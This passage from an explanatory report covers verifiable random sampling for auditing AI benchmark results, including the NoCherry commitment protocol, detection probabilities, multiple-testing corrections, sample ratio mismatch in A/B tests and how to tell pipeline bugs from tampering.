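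Fixing the round in advance keeps the servers on the same round. Karamuk and colleagues sent commitments to three servers with artificial delays of up to 3 seconds. When each server used the next round after the commitment arrived, the servers chose different rounds in 211 of 420 trials. With the fixed round, all 807 accepted submissions used the right one. The developer's software needs an up-to-date round number, however. The servers accepted only 70 percent of immediate submissions when the software relied on a public relay that often lagged behind, and 97 percent when it also used its own clock.

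Once round 5,002 appears, the software combines its value with the hash of the whole commitment, uses the result to shuffle the list and takes 100 questions. The developer reveals these questions and their salts. Anyone can then check the receipts, the beacon value, the selection and the questions, even if the servers have since shut down. If the developer doesn't reveal a selected question, the auditor should count it as a failure.

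The auditor decides in advance which servers must supply receipts. A dishonest server could help the developer backdate a commitment made after the draw, but the developer needs a receipt from every server on the auditor's list, so one honest server is enough to prevent this. With 100,000 items, a laptop took about 0.2 seconds to create the commitment and 0.12 seconds to verify a receipt.

### The chance of selecting a bad item

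If *k* of *n* items are bad and the rule selects *m*, the probability that the sample contains at least one bad item is

1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. If *k* of the items are bad, C(*n* − *k*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose only good ones. With 1,000 questions, 10 of them bad, and a sample of 100, the first bad question stays out of the sample with probability 900/1,000. If it does, the second stays out with probability 899/999, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.35, so the developer goes undetected about a third of the time.

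A dishonest developer can improve these odds by registering several commitments to the same questions. Each commitment uses different salts and therefore has a different hash, so each gets its own sample, even in the same beacon round. The developer then publishes only a sample that contains no bad questions. This is redrawing again, but to hide faults rather than raise a score. A single sample contains a bad question with probability 0.653. With five commitments, the probability that all five samples contain one is 0.653⁵, or about 0.12, so the developer's chance of escape rises from about 0.35 to 0.88.

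| Bad questions among 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 contains one | Chance of escape, one attempt | Chance of escape, five hidden attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 88% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.45% | 2.2% |

Random inspection finds widespread faults easily but often misses rare ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, an auditor needs a sample of about 260 to have a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one of ten bad questions, and a sample of 950 if there is only one. Each audit also makes public the questions that the developer reveals. If five audits each independently draw 10 percent of the same benchmark, about 41 percent of its questions will become public.

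A small sample can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Karamuk and colleagues consider a party that hides one bad item and cares only about its average gain. If the item has a 10 percent chance of being selected, the penalty must be at least nine times what the party gains by escaping detection. If the party secretly makes five attempts at the draw, it is caught only when the item appears in all five samples, so the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

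### One commitment per name

To prevent hidden attempts, the auditor and the developer agree on a name for the audit before it starts. The name consists of the developer's signing key, a label such as "safety benchmark" and a sequence number. Each server is supposed to accept only one commitment under a name, and the auditor requires receipts for the same commitment from every server on the list. If even one server is honest, it will refuse a second commitment, so at most one commitment can get receipts from every server, even if all the others are helping the developer.

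The beacon value is public, so the developer sees the sample as soon as the auditor could. If the sample looks bad, the developer could withhold the receipts, claim that a server had failed and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor queries the servers directly to see what they registered. If any server holds a valid commitment under the agreed name, the developer must complete that audit or fail it. The auditor allows a new name only if every server responds and none has a commitment under the old one.

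This rule can cause an honest developer to fail the audit. If two servers register the commitment but the third is offline or receives it too late, the developer can't get a full set of receipts and can't try again. In the trials where the software used its own clock, partial registration happened only when the last server received the commitment 2.5 or 3 seconds after the first. At those delays, it affected 14 of 40 trials. Using a later beacon round would give slow submissions more time to arrive.

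### What the draw leaves unproved

NoCherry can show that a sample came from the committed list, but not that the list was complete. If a developer deletes unwelcome transcripts before committing to the rest, every check will still pass, so the auditor needs independent records to detect the deletion. Election audits have the same limit. Another critic of the Texas audit wanted officials to investigate whether the voters were eligible, which reading a random sample of ballots can't establish. Adding nonexistent items to the list is riskier for the developer than deleting real ones, because the developer will have nothing to reveal if the draw selects one.

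The protocol also doesn't prove who made a commitment. Anyone can create many signing keys, so a developer could pose as several parties, run an audit under each identity and publish only the best result. Someone outside the protocol has to link each key to an accountable organisation and limit how many identities each organisation can use.

The formula gives only the chance of selecting a bad item, but reviewers may not recognise one. If they spot a wrong answer key only half the time, the chance of catching the developer who has ten bad questions falls from 65 to about 40 percent.

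### What is left for the chi-square test

Recomputing a sample shows that it followed the published rule, but the rule may be biased. The earlier script that favoured 56 of 100 questions would give every outsider the same biased sample. A chi-square test can find such a fault before the real draw. The tester runs the program on old beacon values, which NIST keeps public, and tests the combined counts. In the running example, a thousand old values would give 400,000 draws, enough to detect, with 80 percent power, a subject that comes up 25.23 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

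After the real draw, recomputing the sample is more useful than running a statistical test. Suppose the evaluators had used a beacon and a well-tested program and still drawn 132, 96, 88 and 84 questions from the four pools. If outsiders got the same 400 questions from the same beacon value, the uneven counts would most likely be bad luck. A fair draw produces counts at least this uneven about once in 400 attempts. Evaluators who can't accept that risk can set a quota of 100 questions per pool in the rule before the draw.

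Karamuk and colleagues don't identify any AI laboratory or independent evaluator that uses such draws. They describe TRUCE, an earlier system that commits to secret test items, but its auditor supplies the random numbers, so outsiders can't check whether the auditor chose fairly. The current version of NoCherry is not yet in production use. It is planned for a video benchmark in which several institutions would each commit to their own test cases. The organisers would invite the institutions and allow each only one identity, to prevent repeated attempts under different keys.

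## Responding to an alarm

The running example's counts of 132, 96, 88 and 84 have a p-value of 0.0024. The probability that a fault caused these counts also depends on how common faults are and how often the test detects them.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 percent of an organisation's evaluation runs have a faulty draw, and its test has 80 percent power at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are faulty and the test catches 80 of them. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 sound runs, so only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14 percent, are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

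*f* × power / (*f* × power + (1 − *f*) × *α*)

*f* is the share of runs that are faulty and *α* is the false-alarm rate. A lower threshold makes alarms more reliable, but the test needs more draws to keep the same power. The last column gives the number of draws needed to detect the running example's shares of 33, 24, 22 and 21 percent.

| Alarm if the p-value is below | Alarms that are right | Draws for 80% power |
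|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 300 |
| 1% | 45% | 430 |
| 0.1% | 89% | 600 |
| 0.05% | 94% | 650 |

If an evaluator lowers the significance threshold from 5 to 0.1 percent but still uses 300 draws, about 76 percent of alarms indicate a real fault. However, the test's power is only about 32 percent, so it misses about two in three faults.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, apply the same reasoning to A/B tests, which randomly assign a website's users to two versions of a page. One published test reported that a new design had raised sign-ups and sales by 337 percent, with a p-value of 0.009. The test had so few visitors that its estimated power was only about 3 percent. Even if a third of such ideas worked, a significant result from a test that weak would be false 63 percent of the time.

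These percentages are averages over all alarms, and a p-value just below the threshold is weaker evidence than a much smaller one. To judge their own result, the evaluators in the running example can use the e-process with a prior count of 25. It ended at 22, so the counts are 22 times as probable under a typical small bias as under fair draws. If 1 percent of runs are faulty, the odds of a fault rise from 1:99 to 22:99, a probability of about 18 percent. Most investigations of such a result would therefore find nothing wrong.

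Recomputing a draw from its seed takes minutes, so evaluators could investigate whenever a p-value falls below 1 percent, and withhold a score only if the p-value falls below 0.1 percent or they find a cause.

### Many checks at once

Evaluators might separately check the random draws of subjects, answer positions, graders and reviewed transcripts, and repeat those checks for several models. If they run 20 independent checks at the 5 percent level, a sound pipeline will fail at least one 64 percent of the time.

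The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of checks, so each of the 20 checks has a threshold of 0.25 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below 5 percent. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) describes this as the simplest way to combine p-values without assuming anything about how they depend on each other. The running example's p-value of 0.0024 would narrowly trigger an alarm as one of 20 checks, but not as one of 21. The 5 percent limit is guaranteed only if evaluators count every check they ran, including those that found nothing.

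If a few false alarms are acceptable, evaluators can instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25 percent, the second smallest with 0.5 percent, the third with 0.75 percent, and so on. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and raises an alarm for that check and every check earlier in the order. Its guarantee holds for independent checks. The *Benjamini–Yekutieli* version works for any dependence between checks, but with 20 checks its limits are about 3.6 times smaller. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) reports nine daily checks of how an experiment split its users, and none showed a problem under any of the three corrections.

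Several checks may each give moderate evidence of the same fault. The average of their p-values isn't a valid p-value, but twice the average is, as *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes. E-processes are easier to combine. The value of an e-process when the tester stops is an *e-value*, and the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however dependent they are. *E-values* (2019) proves that averaging is essentially the best method among those that treat all checks alike.

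Suppose four checks give e-values of 50, 30, 3 and 1. Their average is 21, enough for an alarm at 20. The Bonferroni version divides the largest by the number of checks, which gives only 12.5. The Bonferroni value can never exceed the average, as *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (2019) points out. Averaging is less helpful if only one of 20 checks can detect the fault, because that check must reach nearly 400 to bring the average to 20. At the running example's level of bias, this takes about 180 more draws than reaching 20.

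### How websites check their draws

Companies that run A/B tests have years of experience with such alarms. They check for *sample ratio mismatch* with a chi-square test that compares the number of users recorded in each version with the intended split. Many platforms run this test before anyone looks at which version did better.

Judging an uneven split requires the sample size as well as the size of the gap. Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?* describes a test designed to split users equally that records 51.2 and 48.8 percent. That result is unremarkable with 1,000 users (p = 0.45) but would almost never happen by chance with 100,000.

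The p-value threshold for raising an alarm varies. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* sets it at 0.0005, while the SRM Checker, a retired browser extension, used 0.01, according to lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Vermeer, Anderson and Acebal also used 0.01 at the printing company Vista, as described in *Automated Sample Ratio Mismatch (SRM) Detection and Analysis* (2022). They ran the check daily and acknowledged that this raises the false-alarm rate. A sequential test would prevent that increase.

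In *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues (2019) found sample ratio mismatches in about 6 percent of a year's experiments at Microsoft. If Microsoft used the 0.0005 threshold and tested each experiment once, fewer than 1 in 100 of those alarms would be due to chance. In *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2018) report that bias used to affect about 10 percent of the LinkedIn experiments that counted only users who reached the changed part of the site.

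Some causes are faults in the assignment itself. In one case, a bug gave one version 499 of 1,000 groups of users instead of 500. The imbalance was mostly harmless, and detecting it at Microsoft's threshold with 80 percent power would take nearly 19 million users. Lindon and Malek mention a more serious case from Yahoo, where an incorrect hashing algorithm biased the assignment.

The check can also discredit published results. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, examined a study that claimed people click more often on ads with rounded corners. One of its experiments was designed to show both kinds of ad equally often, but the rounded ads were shown 65,495 times and the angular ones 83,331 times, a gap of 46 standard deviations. The advertising platform had chosen whom to show each ad, favouring people likely to click, instead of assigning people at random.

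### Why lost items look like a loaded die

Many mismatches arise after a fair assignment, because some users never reach the final data. Questions in an evaluation can go missing in the same way. For example, the program might draw 528 questions, 132 from each of four pools, but some answers never get a score because the model runs out of time.

| Pool | Drawn | Lost | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 132 | 0 | 132 |
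| Second | 132 | 36 | 96 |
| Third | 132 | 44 | 88 |
| Fourth | 132 | 48 | 84 |
| Total | 528 | 128 | 400 |

The scored questions have the running example's counts, though the draw was fair. If the program draws from pool *i* with probability *pᵢ* and a question from that pool gets a score with probability *sᵢ*, the pool's expected share of the scored questions is

*pᵢsᵢ* / Σ *pⱼsⱼ*

A biased draw with no losses can produce the same shares, so the draw log is needed to distinguish bias from lost questions; the scored counts alone are not enough. A chi-square test of whether all four pools lost the same proportion of questions gives a statistic of 59.4 with three degrees of freedom, which is much stronger evidence than the original 14.4.

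Losses are especially harmful when they depend on how users or models behave. Microsoft's news site MSN increased the number of rotating cards on its home page from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. Some users had clicked so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. After the team fixed the filter, the result reversed. Nie and colleagues describe the opposite problem at eBay, where a new version slowed the site in one country. Bots there acted more slowly, so the filter stopped detecting them and the new version appeared to have about 11 percent more users than the old one.

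In an evaluation, a model that writes long answers may hit the time limit more often, and a filter may remove refusals or unusual transcripts. A trial run with a different model may not reveal these faults. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Online Experimentation Diagnosis and Troubleshooting Beyond AA Validation*, found a similar problem with A/A tests at Yahoo. Companies often run these tests before a real experiment, showing both groups the same version, but many problems appeared only once the versions differed.

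### Finding the cause

LinkedIn's engineers cut the time for an investigation from weeks to hours by automating the checks that had found causes before. For an evaluation, these steps cover the likeliest ones:

1. **Check the test.** The evaluators confirm the intended probabilities and the unit of draw. If four workers shared a seed, the running example's p-value is 0.31 and there is nothing to explain.
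2. **Repeat the draw.** They run the logged version of the code on the same dataset with the logged seed. If the question IDs differ from those in the log, then the code, the data or the log has changed. If they match, the program did make this draw, but it may still be biased.
3. **Compare the draw log with the scored items.** Every drawn question should have a score or a recorded reason for not having one. Counting questions after each stage shows where they disappeared.
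4. **Sort the losses by reason.** Timeouts, refusals, crashes, filters and failed joins between data files each need their own count for each pool.
5. **Split the draws by worker and date.** The bias may come from one machine or begin with one software update.
6. **Test fresh draws.** The evaluators write down the suspected bias, then test it on new seeds, without reusing the draws that raised the alarm.

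Splitting the data can make a local fault much clearer. Suppose three of four workers each drew exactly 25 questions from every pool, and the fourth drew 57, 21, 13 and 9. Their combined draws match the running example's counts, but the fourth worker's chi-square statistic is 57.6, four times the overall figure. Evaluators should correct for the number of splits they try.

The Wikimedia Foundation tested a donation box with rounded corners and saw an apparent 15 percent drop, which the staff found implausible. Splitting the data by date helped to explain the result. The new version's share of the data had fluctuated between 50 and 100 percent because of a bug in the assignment or the recording. At Vista, splitting the data by device showed that a change had slowed pages on mobile phones, so more data from those phones went missing.

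Fabijan and colleagues advise looking for a shared cause if many unrelated experiments fail at once. If the mismatch appears only after someone filters the data, the filter probably caused it.

Fresh draws take little compute because the program can choose questions without sending them to a model. With about 40,000 draws, a test at the 0.1 percent level has 80 percent power to detect a pool that comes up 26 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. This test covers only the drawing code, so to find losses later in the pipeline, the evaluators have to run some questions through the whole pipeline with the same model and time limits.

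### What the bias does to the score

Suppose the model's accuracy in the four pools is 80, 60, 55 and 50 percent. With equal shares, it would score 61.25 percent. With the running example's shares, the expected score is

0.33 × 80 + 0.24 × 60 + 0.22 × 55 + 0.21 × 50 = 63.4 percent

The bias adds 2.15 points, slightly less than the score's standard error of 2.4 points, because the over-represented pool is the easiest.

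Evaluators who don't know each pool's accuracy can still calculate an upper bound on the error. The bound is the total variation distance between the actual and intended shares, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest accuracies. Here the distance is 0.08 and the gap is 30 points, so the error is at most 2.4 points.

To correct the score, the evaluators calculate the accuracy in each pool and average the four figures, weighted by the intended shares. This is the same as weighting each question in the first pool by 100/132, or 0.76, and each in the fourth by 100/84, or 1.19. The corrected score is 61.25 percent, and its standard error is still about 2.4 points.

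Reweighting works only if the scored questions in each pool are a fair sample of that pool. It can't correct a sample that contains only the easier half of every subject, because each subject already has the right number of questions. It also can't make up for a pool with no scored questions. The sample is also unfair if missing scores depend on how the model would have answered, since a model may run out of time on the questions it would have failed.

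In that case, the evaluators can calculate the best and worst possible scores, a method that lukasvermeer.nl recommends for websites. In the example with 128 lost questions, the model passed about 254 of the 400 scored questions. Its score on all 528 would be 48 percent if it had failed every lost question and 72 percent if it had passed them all. Evaluators can get the exact number of lost questions from the draw log, whereas websites have to guess how many users are missing.

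Evaluators can also rerun the lost questions, which is usually better than relying on such wide bounds. If they extend the time limit, they should extend it for every question and every model in the comparison. If the rules already count a timeout as a failure, the score is 48 percent.

### Telling a bug from tampering

A bias that helps the audited party is weak evidence of tampering. Hard questions often take longer, so an ordinary time limit can remove the model's failures and raise its score without anyone intending it.

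If a ten-minute time limit caused the missing answers, each of them should have taken at least ten minutes. An answer that took 40 seconds and then went missing needs another explanation. The auditor can also rerun the missing questions and compare the results with those for scored questions from the same pool that took about as long. If the model fails the missing questions far more often, someone or something probably removed them because of their results.

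A filter that ran before the model answered could not have used those answers, although the party might have learned the results from an earlier run. A filter that someone added after seeing the scores is more suspicious, especially if it affects only one model.

Bugs usually recur, so an accident is more likely than tampering if the same code gives the same bias with fresh seeds, for every model, and has done so since an old software update. If the code is fair but its logged seed doesn't reproduce the reported sample, the auditor should check the versions of the code and data before suspecting that someone edited the list. If the seed does reproduce an uneven sample from fair code, whoever drew it may have been unlucky or may have tried many seeds. Records of abandoned runs, including the model provider's usage logs, could help show which.

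Past experience with websites is a poor guide to how common tampering is. lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* lists 27 causes of mismatch, and only two clearly involve deliberate interference: users sharing a link that puts them in the version with a discount, and someone adding hundreds of invented users to the data their browser sends. Most website users have nothing to gain from distorting an experiment, while an audited party may have a great deal to gain.

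Someone can also plant a line of code that looks like an honest mistake. Statistical tests can show how the line affects the draws, but not why it is there. To find out why, the auditor needs the code's history, the access logs and an explanation from the person who wrote it.
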